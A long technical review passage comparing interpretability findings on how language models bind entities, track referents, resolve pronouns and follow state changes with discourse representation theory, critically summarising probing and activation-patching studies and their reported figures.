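If words that belong together have similar tags, a probe can use the tags to recover whole statements. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt developed such a method in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (2024). Their *propositional probes* look for a binding subspace, a small part of the activation space in which related words have similar vectors, and use it to combine words into statements. For the running text, the output should include lives-in(Ben, Oslo) and works-as(Ben, chef), which closely resemble the conditions in a DRS.

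One test in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) sets the text against a gender stereotype. The text places a nurse in Singapore and a CEO in Canada, then says that the person in Canada is a woman. The model has to go through "Canada" to connect "CEO" with "female". Tulu-2-13B always gave the right gender when the text fitted the stereotype, but was right only about 56% of the time when the text contradicted it. The probing method still found the right link in about 83% of the cases that contradicted the stereotype, compared with about 93% of those that fitted it. These percentages are estimates from the paper's bar charts.

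So a model can answer wrongly even when the right binding is present in its activations, because something else, in this case a stereotype, determines the answer. A purely behavioural test would not have shown that the binding was there.

### How attention uses an index

None of this explains how a tag on "Ben" in the question leads the model to "Oslo", many words earlier. *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash and colleagues, 2025) describes a mechanism called a *lookback*. In the running example, it works roughly like this:

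1. When the model processes "Oslo", it can already attend to "Ben", so it can store an *address* at "Oslo", the index 2, next to the content, the city itself.
2. When the question "Where does Ben live?" arrives, the model copies the index 2 to the last token. This copy is the *pointer*.
3. Attention compares the pointer with the addresses at earlier tokens. The address at "Oslo" matches, so attention gives it a high weight and copies the city to the last token.

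Attention is well suited to this task because it sets its weights by comparing the vector at the current token with the vectors at earlier tokens. Feng and Steinhardt had already suspected that some attention heads, the separate units that make these comparisons, were comparing binding IDs.

With the lookback, the facts about Ben's city and job can each stay at the word that states them, and the model needs only a shared index to retrieve them on demand. It doesn't have to gather them in one place, as on a file card.

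### When the order index isn't enough

Both Feng and Steinhardt's main experiments and the lookback study used only two or three groups of entities. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, extended the lists to twenty and found that models use three kinds of signal:

- A *positional* signal gives the place of the right group in the list, like an order index.
- A *lexical* signal gives the word that the question asks about, such as "Ana", and the model looks for the group that contains it.
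- A *reflexive* signal points directly to the answer's own token.

The three normally lead to the same answer, so telling them apart takes a pair of texts designed to make them disagree. The running example needs a fourth person for this, and we can leave out the jobs:

- **Original text:** Ana lives in Lima, Ben lives in Oslo, Cara lives in Rome, Dan lives in Cairo. Where does Dan live?
- **Second text:** Ben lives in Lima, Ana lives in Rome, Cara lives in Oslo, Dan lives in Cairo. Where does Ana live?

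The researchers run the model on both texts and copy the vector at the last token from the second run into the original one, just before the layer at which the model retrieves the answer. The new answer reveals which signal the copied vector contained:

| Signal in the copied vector | Answer in the original text |
|---|---|
| Positional: the second group | Oslo |
| Lexical: the group with "Ana" | Lima |
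| Reflexive: the token "Rome" | Rome |
| None that the model uses | Cairo |

With twenty groups, the positional signal almost entirely determined the answer at the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the answers. Many of the other answers came from groups close to the right position, so the signal was still present but less precise. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found this pattern in nine models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

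Which of the other signals takes over depends on word order. The lexical signal is strongest when the question asks for the last item in a group, as in "Where does Ben live?" In "Who lives in Oslo?", the answer, "Ben", comes before "Oslo" in the text. A decoder can't use later words when it processes earlier ones, so nothing at "Ben" can mark him as the person in Oslo. The model instead stores a pointer to "Ben" at "Oslo", called the reflexive signal, and uses it to answer the question.

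Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested whether the reflexive "pointer" is simply the answer itself by using second texts whose answer didn't occur in the original. The model didn't give that answer when they copied the vector before the retrieval layer, but did when they copied it one layer later. So before retrieval, the vector contained a pointer that had nothing to point to in the original text.

To find out how the signals combine, they fitted a formula that gives a score to each group i in the list:

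score(i) = w_pos · N(i; p, σ²) + w_lex · [i = l] + w_ref · [i = r]

Here p, l and r are the groups selected by the positional, lexical and reflexive signals. N is a bell curve centred on p, with a width σ that depends on p. The square brackets equal 1 if the statement inside them is true and 0 otherwise, and the w's are weights learned from the model's behaviour. The formula's predictions for Gemma 2 2B had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. A positional signal that selected exactly one group scored 0.44, lower than giving every group the same probability (0.50).

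That comparison understates how well the order index works. Spreading the positional signal out as a bell curve, without the other two signals, raised the similarity to between 0.69 and 0.84, depending on which item the question asked for. The experiment also makes the signals point to different entities, which ordinary texts don't do. When the researchers made the positional signal point to the same entity as one of the others, the model consistently chose that entity.

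The number of groups seems to matter more than the length of the text. Padding shorter lists with filler sentences to the length of a twenty-group list hardly changed the pattern. But with about 10,000 tokens of filler, the positional signal almost vanished in the first half of the list, except for the first group, and the lexical signal weakened too.

### A grid of entities and relations

One number per person leaves a gap in the explanation. Ben's tag matches both "Oslo" and "chef", so the model needs something else to choose between them. In the 2026 paper on cells, Dai and colleagues propose a second index, for the relation. The running text then fills a grid:

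| | lives in (relation 1) | works as (relation 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Ana (entity 1) | Lima | judge |
| Ben (entity 2) | Oslo | chef |
| Cara (entity 3) | Rome | pilot |

Each number gives the order in which the text introduces the entity or relation, and each fact has its own cell. "Chef" is in cell (2, 2).

The paper explicitly sets this scheme beside discourse representation theory. One of its examples is about a table and a brush, with this DRS:

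[x, y : table(x), brush(y), manufactured_in(x, Australia), designed_in(y, France), ...]

The grid replaces both the referents and the names of the relations with numbers, so Australia goes in cell (1, 1) and France in cell (2, 2). It therefore keeps less information than the DRS does. Nobody could tell from the numbers alone whether the brush was designed in France or banned there.

To look for the grid in a model, Dai and colleagues generated descriptions of three entities with four facts each and had GPT-4o-mini turn them into short stories, 1,000 in each of five domains, such as cities and jobs. They used a form of linear regression to predict both indexes from the vector at each fact, such as "Oslo" or "chef". In Llama3-8B-Instruct, where each vector has 4,096 numbers, two to five dimensions were enough for a nearly perfect fit. The signal was strongest around layer 15 of 32. Regressions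 trained on random indexes fitted poorly. Results for Qwen3-8B were similar to those for Llama.

The dimensions seem to encode order rather than exact numbers. The regression could predict 1, 3, 9 and 27 almost as well as 1, 2, 3 and 4.

The next step was to move the indexes and see what the model answered. A direct question like "What is Ben's job?" might allow the model to find a matching phrase in the text, so the researchers used an analogy instead. For the running text, it would be "given like Ana to Lima, Ben to?" The answer is Oslo, and the model should find it by taking relation 1 from "Lima" and entity 2 from "Ben". This gives two predictions:

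- Moving the relation index of "Lima" in the question from 1 to 2 should change the answer from "Oslo" to "chef".
- Moving the entity index of "Ben" in the question from 2 to 3 should change it from "Oslo" to "Rome".

In the experiments, both kinds of edit lowered the score of the original answer and raised the score of the predicted one. Editing the last token, where the two indexes should come together, had the same effect. Increasing the disturbance within these few dimensions also made the model's answers much less accurate, while disturbances in random directions made little difference. The model clearly uses these dimensions, but it is less clear how reliably the edits work, because the steering results are changes in word scores, not the share of answers that changed.

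A simple counter could also produce a grid if every story listed the same facts in the same order. Dai and colleagues therefore shuffled the facts about the second and third entities, which is like giving Ben's job before his city. The relation indexes still mostly followed the order in which the story first introduced the relations. A regression trained on shuffled stories explained about 80% of the variation in the original ones, and vice versa. The fit also stayed good when a story left the first entity for others and later returned to it by repeating its noun.

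The evidence that the grid is the same in every domain is weaker. A regression trained on one domain often failed in another until the researchers added the average difference between the two domains' vectors as a correction. But they calculated a separate correction for each cell, so the correction itself could reveal which cell a fact belonged to. They acknowledge this possibility, and in some cases the correction alone predicted the indexes better than the uncorrected activations did. Feng and Steinhardt's exchange of tags between tasks is better evidence that models reuse the same indexes.

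The relation index, too, mixes order with some of the relation's meaning. Facts whose relations have similar meanings, such as "works as" and "serves as", are close together in the grid, while facts about jobs that a person hates are further away.

In the test with the nurse and the CEO, a probe for the entity index found the right person in 95% of texts that fitted the stereotype and 94% of those that contradicted it. In documents written by people, the indexes were easier to recover when the document resembled the regression's training texts, so it is not yet clear how much of the grid appears when a model processes ordinary prose.

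### Who did what to whom

The relations so far connect a person to a city or a job, so it is clear which entity fills which role. When a relation connects two people, either could fill either role. "Ana hired Ben" and "Ben hired Ana" contain the same words, but if x is Ana and y is Ben, the first gives hired(x, y) and the second hired(y, x). Assigning each entity to its role is called *role-filler binding*.

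Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, tested whether this information is present in the part of a model's activations that is easiest to turn into words. Gurnee and colleagues identified that part earlier the same year, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For every word in the model's vocabulary, they calculated the direction in the activations that, on average, makes the model more likely to produce that word. The few directions that are especially active at any moment form the *verbalizable workspace*. A researcher can list the words for these directions, but the list might be the same for "Ana hired Ben" and "Ben hired Ana".

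The test sentences included "The doctor treated the lawyer" and its passive version, along with other constructions that put the same person first or second in either role. This prevents a probe from succeeding just by checking who comes first. The researchers trained linear probes to detect whether a given person was the one who acted:

| What the probe used | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
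|---|---|---|---|
| The whole residual stream vector | 98.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| The vector without the workspace | 98.4% | 94.9% | 97.4% |
| A random part of the same size as the workspace | 64.3% | 58.9% | 59.0% |
| The workspace | 58.7% | 57.3% | 57.4% |

Guessing gives 50% accuracy, so the workspace contains hardly any information about roles. Removing it from the vector barely lowers the probe's accuracy. This fits well with the earlier findings. A signal that means "entity 2" doesn't correspond to any particular word, so a method that looks for words is likely to miss it.

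The probes got their high scores on pairs of people they had seen during training, so the scores don't prove that the models have a general signal for "the one who acts". When Dawlah and colleagues trained the probes on some pairs, such as doctor and nurse, and tested them on another, accuracy with the whole vector fell to about 28% at the end of the sentence, well below chance. At the word for the person, it was around 60%. Much of what the probes learned was therefore probably specific to the training pairs.

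Attempts to swap roles by editing the workspace are harder to interpret. In two of the three models, pushing the activations in a fitted direction changed which person the model named. But this had about the same effect on both versions of a sentence, so it seems to have changed the model's answer without swapping the roles. The edits may also have been too weak, since a separate check of the editing method failed in all three models.

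Removing the ten most active workspace directions at the person's word lowered Gemma-3-27B-IT's accuracy on questions about who acted from 99% to 74%, while removing a random part of the same size did almost no harm. The same intervention hardly affected Qwen3.6-27B. In Gemma-3-12B, accuracy fell from 88% to 74%, but performance also fell on a comparison task that didn't involve roles, so the result doesn't show whether the damage was specific to binding. The workspace therefore plays some part in processing roles in at least one model, even though a probe can recover little information about them there.

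### Is an order index a discourse referent?

An order index has three of the most important properties of a discourse referent. It carries little or no information about the entity's name. It can be changed separately from the name, and the entity's facts change with it. Models also reuse it, so the first person in one text gets much the same index as the first person in another, just as a semanticist can use x in every new DRS. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) strictly tests for the first and third properties. It estimates the indices from half of the entities and applies them to the other half, so a successful swap can't depend on particular words.

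The index follows the order of mention, but this isn't a serious objection by itself, because the choice of labels doesn't matter in the theories, and Heim's file cards are numbered too.

A more serious difference is that the index belongs to a group of words, not to an individual. Ana and Lima get the same number because they are in the same pair. In Kamp's theory, each has its own referent and a separate condition records that Ana lives in Lima, so the theory can easily handle a text that goes on to describe Lima. A model would then have to give Lima its own index, and Dai and colleagues leave open how.

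The blurring in long lists has no counterpart in the theories either. In a DRS, x₁₀ is as distinct from x₁₁ as it is from x₁, while a model that has to retrieve the tenth person is much more likely to pick the eleventh by mistake than the first. This might only be a memory limit. People also remember the beginning and end of a list best, and nobody takes that as evidence against Kamp's account of what they understand. But the models also compensate by searching for the name instead of using the index. Searching for "Ana" can't help when a text is about two unnamed farmers, and semanticists introduced discourse referents to handle exactly this kind of text.

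Researchers have not yet tested whether the index stays with an individual when the text uses a pronoun. Many of the stories in the cell experiments use "he", and the facts that follow still get the right person's index. But the stories usually describe one person at a time, so "he" nearly always refers to the person just named. A model could get these right by keeping the current index until a new name appears.

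A better test would separate order of mention from identity, with a text such as "Ana met Ben. He lives in Oslo, and she lives in Lima." Oslo is the first city mentioned, but Ben, who lives there, is the second person mentioned. If the model only counts words of each kind, "Oslo" should have index 1, like "Ana". If the index works like a discourse referent, "Oslo" should have Ben's index, and swapping Ana's and Ben's indexes should swap the cities the model gives for them.

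## Do models distinguish new entities from familiar ones and link pronouns to them?

A model can use an index for each entity to keep Ana's facts apart from Ben's, but it must also determine whether a mention needs a new index or refers back to an old one. In Heim's theory, the novelty-familiarity condition governs this choice. *FSLI* (2025), a hand-built program for reasoning about orderings, implements the condition as two operations. The word "a" triggers *createEntity*, which makes a label for a new entity and adds it to the context. The word "the" triggers *getEntity*, which looks up the label that fits the description.

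To do the same, a language model would first have to recognise whether a phrase refers to an entity ("a farmer" in "He is a farmer" does not). It would then have to classify the entity as new or old and, if old, find its index. This last step is hardest for pronouns, because "it" provides almost no description to search with.

### Probing for new and old entities

Loáiciga, Beyer and Schlangen (2022), in *New or Old?*, looked for this distinction in ordinary written English. They used ARRAU, a corpus in which annotators marked each mention of an entity as new to the text or old. If an article mentions "a plant gene" and then "the gene", the first mention is new and the second is old. Most of the experiments used Transformer-XL, a language model designed for long texts.

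In the easier of two tasks, the probe received a mention and had to decide whether it was new or old. The researchers compared the model's activations with fastText vectors, which are the same for a word in every text. These are the accuracies for whole phrases, including their articles:

| What the probe used | Mention alone | Mention and earlier text |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer-XL activations | 85% | 87% |
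| fastText vectors | 78% | 82% |
| Rule: pronouns and phrases with "the" are old | 71% | – |
| Guess "new" every time | 60% | – |

GPT-2 did about as well as Transformer-XL on a set of shorter documents.

The simple rule does badly because "the" doesn't reliably mark old entities. About a third of the phrases the rule labelled old were new. The probe on Transformer-XL must therefore detect more than articles, and adding the earlier text to its input hardly helps, so the vectors at the mention already contain most of the information it needs. But the fastText probe, which can also use the article and repeated words, gets 82%. The model's own processing adds only five points, and without patching experiments, it is unknown whether the model uses the distinction.

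In the harder task, the probe also had to find the mentions. Loáiciga and colleagues measured this with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed mentions and false ones. When the probe had to find only the main word of each mention, it scored 0.78, compared with 0.56 for the rule. When it had to find whole phrases, it scored 0.66 and the rule scored 0.67. In over 60% of the errors they counted, the probe had labelled a mention where the annotators had marked none. The probe was therefore weakest at deciding which phrases set up a discourse referent, which was Karttunen's original question.

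### Definiteness without articles

A probe can't rely on articles in Chinese, because a bare noun such as the word for "dog" can mean "a dog" or "the dog". In *Computational Modelling of Plurality and Definiteness in Chinese Noun Phrases*, Liu, Chen and van Deemter (2024) collected about 124,000 noun phrases from television subtitles and labelled them using their English translations. Only about 16% contained an explicit marker of definiteness. The best fine-tuned language model reached an F1 of 82.3 out of 100, compared with 71.8 for a simple classifier that used short sequences of words.

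So definiteness is fairly predictable from context, but this isn't strong evidence for Heim's rule. The models' input was only the sentence containing the phrase. When Liu and colleagues added the surrounding sentences, which should help show whether an entity is familiar, the predictions got worse. They suspect the extra text made it harder for the classifier to pick out the relevant information. The labels are also uncertain. When pairs of native speakers labelled 200 phrases from scratch, both agreed with the corpus on definiteness only 53% of the time. And because the researchers fine-tuned the models for this task, the results don't show what the models encoded beforehand.

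*LIEDER* (2024), a behavioural test in English, found that language models often fail to recognise that "John owns a dog and Mark owns a dog too" introduces two dogs. *FSLI* would also have trouble distinguishing the dogs, because it gives entities with the same description the same label.

Prior mention may also be too narrow a definition of familiarity, since people can say "the sun" without having mentioned it before. *An Experimental Investigation of the Role of Uniqueness and Familiarity* found that both uniqueness and prior mention help people identify what a definite phrase refers to, and that uniqueness helps more. Coppock (2024), in *Existence, uniqueness and familiarity*, argues that if familiarity doesn't require prior mention, no data could distinguish a theory based on familiarity from one based on uniqueness in a situation. So whether a probe for prior mention succeeds or fails,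 the result may not settle what "the" means to a model.

### Which pronoun for the technician?

A model that reuses the right index should also keep using the right pronoun. Consider this text:

> The technician was tired because they had slept badly. The customer was cheerful; she had just had lunch. The technician said that ___ had finished the repair.

People almost always fill the gap with "they". Language models are much less reliable, and a single sentence about a second person can lower their accuracy by 34%. Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, tested three mechanisms that could determine a model's choice:

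- *Group binding* retrieves the technician together with the pronoun that the text used for them, and gives "they".
- *Recency* repeats the latest pronoun, and gives "she".
- *Stereotype* uses the association between technicians and men, and gives "he".

Only group binding resembles reading a fact from a file card. The researchers looked for all three mechanisms using a version of distributed alignment search that also learns how many dimensions to swap. They built three sets of 14,400 text pairs. In each set, two of the mechanisms predicted the same pronoun for the text that supplied the activations, which helped to isolate the third.

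They found all three mechanisms in each of the six models they searched, which had 1 to 13 billion parameters. At the best layer for each mechanism, 60% to 100% of the swaps had the predicted effect. Recency occupied a clearly separate part of the activations. Group binding and stereotype overlapped, which makes sense because both link the word "technician" to a pronoun.

To find out how the mechanisms share control, Trinley and colleagues fitted a formula that scores each pronoun a:

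score(a) = w_G · [a = g] + w_R(r) · [a = r] + w_S(s) · [a = s]

Here group binding predicts the pronoun g, recency predicts r and stereotype predicts s. The square brackets and weights work as in the formula for the positional, lexical and reflexive signals. Across ten models with up to 72 billion parameters, the similarity between this formula's predictions and the models' probabilities ranged from 0.915 to 0.995.

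The paper describes this as explaining 91–99.5% of the models' behaviour, which makes the result sound better than it is. The percentage measures how similar two probability distributions are, not how many answers the formula predicts correctly, and even group binding alone scores at least 0.86 in nine of the ten models.

Removing group binding from the formula lowered the similarity by at most 0.024, and raised it by 0.022 for one model. Trinley and colleagues conclude that the models' pronoun choices depend mostly on recency and stereotype. But the formula gives group binding a single weight, while recency and stereotype each get a separate weight for each pronoun. The weights for recency and stereotype can therefore also reflect a model's general preference for "he" over "they", which may make group binding look less important than it is.

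Their experiments with attention heads suggest that a model sometimes has the right pronoun available but predicts a different one. In Qwen2.5-7B, disabling a single head that seemed to copy recent pronouns raised accuracy from 46% to 90%. In the smallest model, OLMo-2-1B, disabling eleven heads that seemed to retrieve the technician's pronoun lowered accuracy from 94% to 16%, while disabling eleven random heads lowered it by only 7 points. But the technician's pronoun in the published example for this test is "he", so those eleven heads could equally be retrieving the stereotype rather than the pronoun given in the text.

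Discourse representation theory treats the two kinds of error differently. The customer is an accessible referent, so the theory permits the continuation "The technician said that she had finished the repair", though it is unlikely because technicians do the repairs. "He" is worse, because the text doesn't refer to anyone as "he". A score that counts both errors the same way can't show whether a model has lost track of the referents or chosen the wrong one.

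Training on step-by-step reasoning helps models interpret pronouns somewhat better. *Training in Step-by-Step Formal Reasoning Improves Pronominal Reasoning in Language Models* (Gautam, 2026) compared six open models with versions trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, most of it about mathematics, code and logic. Accuracy on six pronoun datasets rose by 31% in relative terms. Part of the gain came from following instructions better, and mentioning another person in the text still lowered accuracy. All the models in both studies are much weaker than the best systems of late 2026, so their error rates are probably out of date. The competition between mechanisms may persist in stronger models, but nobody has tested this.

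### Plural referents

After "Ana met Ben at the station. They took a taxi", "they" refers to a pair that no single phrase in the text describes. Kamp and Reyle's 1993 textbook on discourse representation theory handles this with *summation*, a rule that combines existing referents into a new plural one. Leaving out some detail, the DRS is:

[x, y, Z : Ana(x), Ben(y), met(x,y), Z = x ⊕ y, took-a-taxi(Z)]

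The symbol ⊕ forms a group from two individuals. Both x and y stay in the DRS, so later sentences can use "she", "he" or "they". The phrase "Ana and Ben" introduces the group immediately, but if a text mentions them separately, the reader has to form the group later. The textbook has no matching rule for subtraction, which is why the missing marble in Partee's example has no referent for "it".

In *A Circuit for Plural Reference*, Dang, Nouwen and Poesio (2026) studied how models choose between singular and plural pronouns. They wrote 300 prompts like "When John saw Mary and her sister, he waved at", where "them" is a natural next word. In another 300, a bike or other object replaced the sister, making "her" more natural. They then swapped activations between the two kinds of prompt, using both ordinary activation patching and *path patching*, which holds the other components at their original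 values to isolate one component's direct effect.

In Qwen3-1.7B, they found three groups of attention heads:

- *Pronoun interpretation heads* link pronouns to earlier mentions. In layer 13, one such head attends from "he" to "John" and from "her" to "Mary". If the researchers add "them" to the prompt, it attends to the whole phrase "Mary and her sister".
- *Plurality formation heads* pick out the people who could form a group. The strongest is in layer 17. At the last word before the gap, it attends to the whole phrase if the text has "Mary and her sister", but almost ignores the sister if it has "Mary with her sister".
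- *Pronoun selection heads* have the most direct effect on the output. There are two in layer 23, and they attend to both Mary and her sister when "them" is likely, but mainly to Mary when the other item is a bike.

The more attention the selection heads gave the second entity relative to the first, the more the model favoured the plural (a correlation of about 0.78). The researchers found similar heads in a smaller Qwen3 model and in GPT-2 medium.

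They also measured how the wording affects the choice. Adding up the coefficients of their regression gives the following estimates of the plural pronoun's probability minus the singular's, so a positive number means that the model prefers "them":

| Second entity | Joined by "and" | Joined by "with" |
|---|---|---|
| Mary … David | +0.33 | −0.34 |
| Mary … her brother | +0.13 | −0.46 |
| Mary … her bike | −0.53 | −0.63 |

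Both effects match psycholinguists' finding that people are more likely to group entities that are similar or joined by "and". However, the figures for the bike exaggerate the effect of similarity, because Dang and colleagues deliberately chose verbs that don't suit objects, such as "waved at". A model could avoid "them" just because people don't wave at bikes. The difference between David and "her brother" doesn't have this problem, but it is much smaller.

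Summation explains only part of this. The difference between "and" and "with" fits the theory quite well, since "Mary and David" introduces a sum and "Mary with David" does not. But the rule can form a sum of Mary and her bike just as it can of Mary and her brother, so it doesn't explain the effect of similarity.

It is also unclear whether the model forms anything like Z. When the researchers replaced the information that the selection heads read at "sister" with the information from "bike", "them" became much less likely. Changing the heads' query at the last word, which helps determine where they attend, had no effect. The deciding information is therefore present at "sister" before the model predicts the pronoun. That information could be a record of the group, or merely the fact that a sister is a person, in which case the selection heads could combine her with Mary only when the model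 predicts the pronoun.

If the model stores a sum, the group should have its own index, separate from the order indices of its members. Swapping that index should change whom "them" refers to without affecting "her". Dang and colleagues studied only joined phrases, so a good test would use texts like the one about Ana and Ben at the station, in which no phrase contains both people.

### Choosing between permitted antecedents

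In "Mary asked her daughter Sally if she understood the assignment", most readers take "she" to be Sally, because people usually ask about what the listener knows. If "tutor" replaces "daughter", "she" is more likely to be Mary, who wants an expert's opinion of her understanding. In discourse representation theory, Mary and Sally are both candidates for "she" in either case.

Simovic and Chambers (2026), in *Perspective Reasoning as a Determinant of Entities’ Prominence in Discourse*, measured how strong such preferences are in people:

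| Sentence | Readers who chose the first person named |
|---|---|
| Madeline told Anna that she remembers when the lecture starts. | 99.8% |
| Madeline asked Anna if she remembers when the lecture starts. | 0.2% |
| Stella asked Emily if she could have another slice of cake. | 91.4% |
| Max asked his son Gerald if he understood the assignment correctly. | 12.5% |
| Max asked his tutor Gerald if he understood the assignment correctly. | 85.8% |

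The verb "asked" can't explain the answers by itself, because it occurs in four of the sentences and the preference reverses twice. The same researchers had already found nearly unanimous choices when the pronoun was an object, as in "Nina asked Mary if modern art interests her". The pronoun's grammatical role made almost no difference. In *The Pragmatics of Characters’ Mental Perspectives in Pronominal Reference Resolution*, Simovic and Chambers (2023) took this as evidence that readers reason about who knows what.

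Leon Villagra, Simovic and Chambers (2025), in *The emergence of flexible perspective reasoning in large language models*, looked for perspective reasoning inside language models. They identified layers whose activations affect the choice of antecedent and altered those activations to establish a causal link. They also compared versions of a model from different points in training to see when a bias towards the subject of the sentence appears and when more flexible inferences appear. The study is a one-page abstract with no scores, so it is better evidence that researchers can study perspective reasoning this way than that models are good at it.

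Other preferences depend on prominence in the text. Zhang, Chinta and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Like Anaphor Resolution in Large Language Models*, gave five open models texts from classic reading experiments. They measured *surprisal*, which is higher the lower the probability the model gives a word, at phrases such as "the metal furniture" that refer back to an antecedent. In the first experiment, the antecedent was about six or about fifteen sentences back, and the text's title either focused on it or didn't. In four of the five models, surprisal was lowest when the antecedent was near and the title focused on it, and highest when it was distant and the title didn't, as people's reading times would predict. None of the models showed the expected pattern when the researchers varied how typical the antecedent was of its category and how typical a competing object was.

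Accessibility in Kamp's theory has no such degrees. A referent in the main box is exactly as accessible after fifteen sentences as after one.

Models also seem less sensitive than people to whether a pronoun is ambiguous. *Correct-Detect* (2025) compared sentences whose meaning favours one antecedent with sentences whose meaning favours neither. People's answers were much less consistent when the pronoun was ambiguous, and this shift was about four times as large as in the models. A model may therefore confidently choose one antecedent even when the text gives no reason to prefer it.

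Graded preferences don't refute a theory that lists permitted antecedents, because Kamp deliberately left the choice among them to other kinds of knowledge. But they make a model's choices harder to interpret, because when a model gives a pronoun a low probability, the referent may be unavailable or just far back in the text.

The model might give every earlier entity a single score that combines recency, topic, plausibility and grammar, rather than keep a separate list of permitted antecedents. A referent under negation would then score very low. One way to test between these possibilities is to make a forbidden antecedent more and more plausible. A model that uses a single score should eventually choose that antecedent even though the grammar forbids it, whereas if the model keeps a list, plausibility should affect only its choice among the permitted antecedents.

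## Do models update a stored state after each sentence?

The fourth of the six predictions was that a model updates its state at the end of each sentence, before anyone asks a question. Lookbacks cast some doubt on this, because with them a model can leave each fact where it appears in the text and retrieve it only when a question requires it.

### Two ways to follow a swap

A text with a single change is enough to separate the two possibilities:

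> The coin is in Box A, the key is in Box B and the drum is in Box C. Swap the contents of Box A and Box B. What is in Box A?

A model that makes an *incremental update* works out the new arrangement by the end of the second sentence, so it only has to read off the answer when the question comes. A model that relies on *retrieval on demand* leaves the coin and the key where the first sentence put them. When the question names Box A, the model uses the swap sentence to redirect its search to Box B, and finds the key there. Both models answer "the key", so we have to look at their activations to tell them apart:

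| Experiment | Incremental update | Retrieval on demand |
|---|---|---|
| Probe the full stop after the swap | Finds the new contents of all three boxes | Finds that A and B swapped, but not the new contents |
| Probe the end of the question | Can still find the contents of all three boxes | Finds only the contents of Box A |
| Replace the vector at the full stop with one from a text that swaps B and C | Changes the answer for every box | Changes few answers, or none |
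| Replace the vector at "key" in the later layers | Has no effect, because the model has already copied the key into the new state | Changes the answer |

### Probing for every box at once

Tang and colleagues looked for the full arrangement in CodeLlama 13B and Llama 3.1 70B, using the box task. They trained linear probes on the vector at the last word before the answer, the "the" in "Box 1 contains the". For each of the 100 possible objects, a *global* probe had to predict which box it was in, if any, and a *local* probe had to predict only whether it was in the queried box. A third probe had to predict whether the text had mentioned the object.

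With CodeLlama, the global probes' accuracy for the objects in the text stayed below 0.3 in every layer, compared with about 0.12 for guessing. The local probes reached nearly 0.9, compared with about 0.5 for guessing. The probes for mentioned objects also did well, so the vector contains information about the other boxes' objects, but not about where they are. Llama showed the same pattern.

By the last word of the question, the model has read which box it is being asked about, so it might have dropped a full arrangement that it had stored earlier. Tang and colleagues therefore also probed the full stop after the last operation, but the probes did worse there. They then probed the box number inside each operation, where a model could store that box's contents so far. CodeLlama's probes found only 29% of the objects that were in the box, and 13% of the objects they predicted were actually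 there. At the end of the question, the figures were 63% and 57%.

These negative results have two weaknesses. The probes inside the operations used only the last layer, which mostly serves to predict the next token, so they could have missed a state stored in the middle layers. The models were also bad at the task in this setting. After one change to a box, and excluding empty boxes, CodeLlama listed the exact contents 12.6% of the time and Llama 28.8%. Llama got 91.3% right when the prompt included two worked examples, but the researchers didn't probe it with that prompt, and a model that can do the task may store more.

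A model could also work incrementally by processing the changes to Box 1 one at a time across its layers, after reading the question. If so, probes for the box's earlier contents should do best in earlier layers. Tang and colleagues tested this on texts for which the models had answered correctly, and found that the earlier and final contents were easiest to read at around the same layers. The models seem to gather the relevant operations in parallel.

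### A tag that removes an object everywhere

CodeLlama processed an instruction to add an object much as it processed a description of where the object is. For both "Put the watch into Box 1" and "The watch is in Box 1", it used a lookback and passed the order index along in the same part of the activation space.

Removing an object is harder to study, because success means that the model doesn't produce a particular word. Tang and colleagues compared the score that CodeLlama gave an object with and without an instruction to remove it. The instruction lowered the object's rank relative to the other objects in the text, even when the instruction concerned a different box from the one in the question. Probes detected a "removed" signal at both the object's name and the box number. Erasing the signal at the box number had no effect, but erasing it at the object's name in the early layers brought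 the object back into the answer.

So the model uses a tag on the object that doesn't record which box the object left. This never causes an error in the original task, since each object is in only one place. But it should cause errors in three kinds of text that the original task lacks. The table gives the failure rates mentioned earlier and the share of failures that the researchers repaired by erasing the tag at the best single layer.

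| Text | CodeLlama 13B fails | Repaired | Llama 3.1 70B fails | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removes the hat from a box that it isn't in | 84% | 66% | 49% | 59% |
| Removes one of two pills | 56% | 73% | 27% | 74% |
| Removes the peach, then puts it in another box | 62% | 24% | 1% | 50% |

Predicting new errors from a mechanism and then repairing them is strong evidence for that mechanism, at least for the first two kinds of error. Erasing the tag helped much less with the peach, presumably because the model also has to represent that the "put" came after the "remove". The 50% for Llama means little because it is based on only about three texts (1% of 300). Llama's near-perfect score on the peach suggests that the larger model can somehow take the order into account.

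In a discourse representation structure (DRS), "Remove the hat from Box 0" would concern a relation between two referents, the hat and the box, but CodeLlama's tag involves only one of them. The pill example suggests that the tag may not belong to a referent at all, because a tag on the first pill's index should not affect the second pill.

### Redirecting the search when the question comes

Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, studied a single swap among three boxes, as in the example with the coin and the key. They used two Gemma and two Llama models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. If the boxes have the indexes 1, 2 and 3, retrieval on demand amounts to applying a rule ρ to the index of the box in the question:

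ρ(1) = 2, ρ(2) = 1, ρ(3) = 3

For Box A, the model starts with index 1, changes it to 2 and retrieves the object whose index is 2. The objects' indexes never change.

The researchers patched activations between 300 pairs of texts to trace how each piece of information reached the answer. Information about the object came directly from its first mention, in the later layers. Information about the boxes came through the swap sentence and the question. If the model had built a representation of the new arrangement at the swap, information about the object should have passed through the swap sentence too.

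They also patched the full stop after the swap. This affected the answer for the box the original question asked about, but didn't carry over a new arrangement for all three boxes. Patching the last token before the answer had a stronger and more consistent effect, but this comparison has limited value because everything the model uses has to reach that token. The new arrangement could also be spread over several words of the swap sentence, in which case patching only the full stop would miss most of it.

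Oh and Demberg then narrowed down the attention heads involved to 38 of the 672 in Gemma 2 9B. With the other heads' outputs fixed at their averages, the model still preferred the right object in 89% of texts, compared with 100% for the full model and 34% when 38 random heads were kept instead. Guessing among the three objects would give about 33%.

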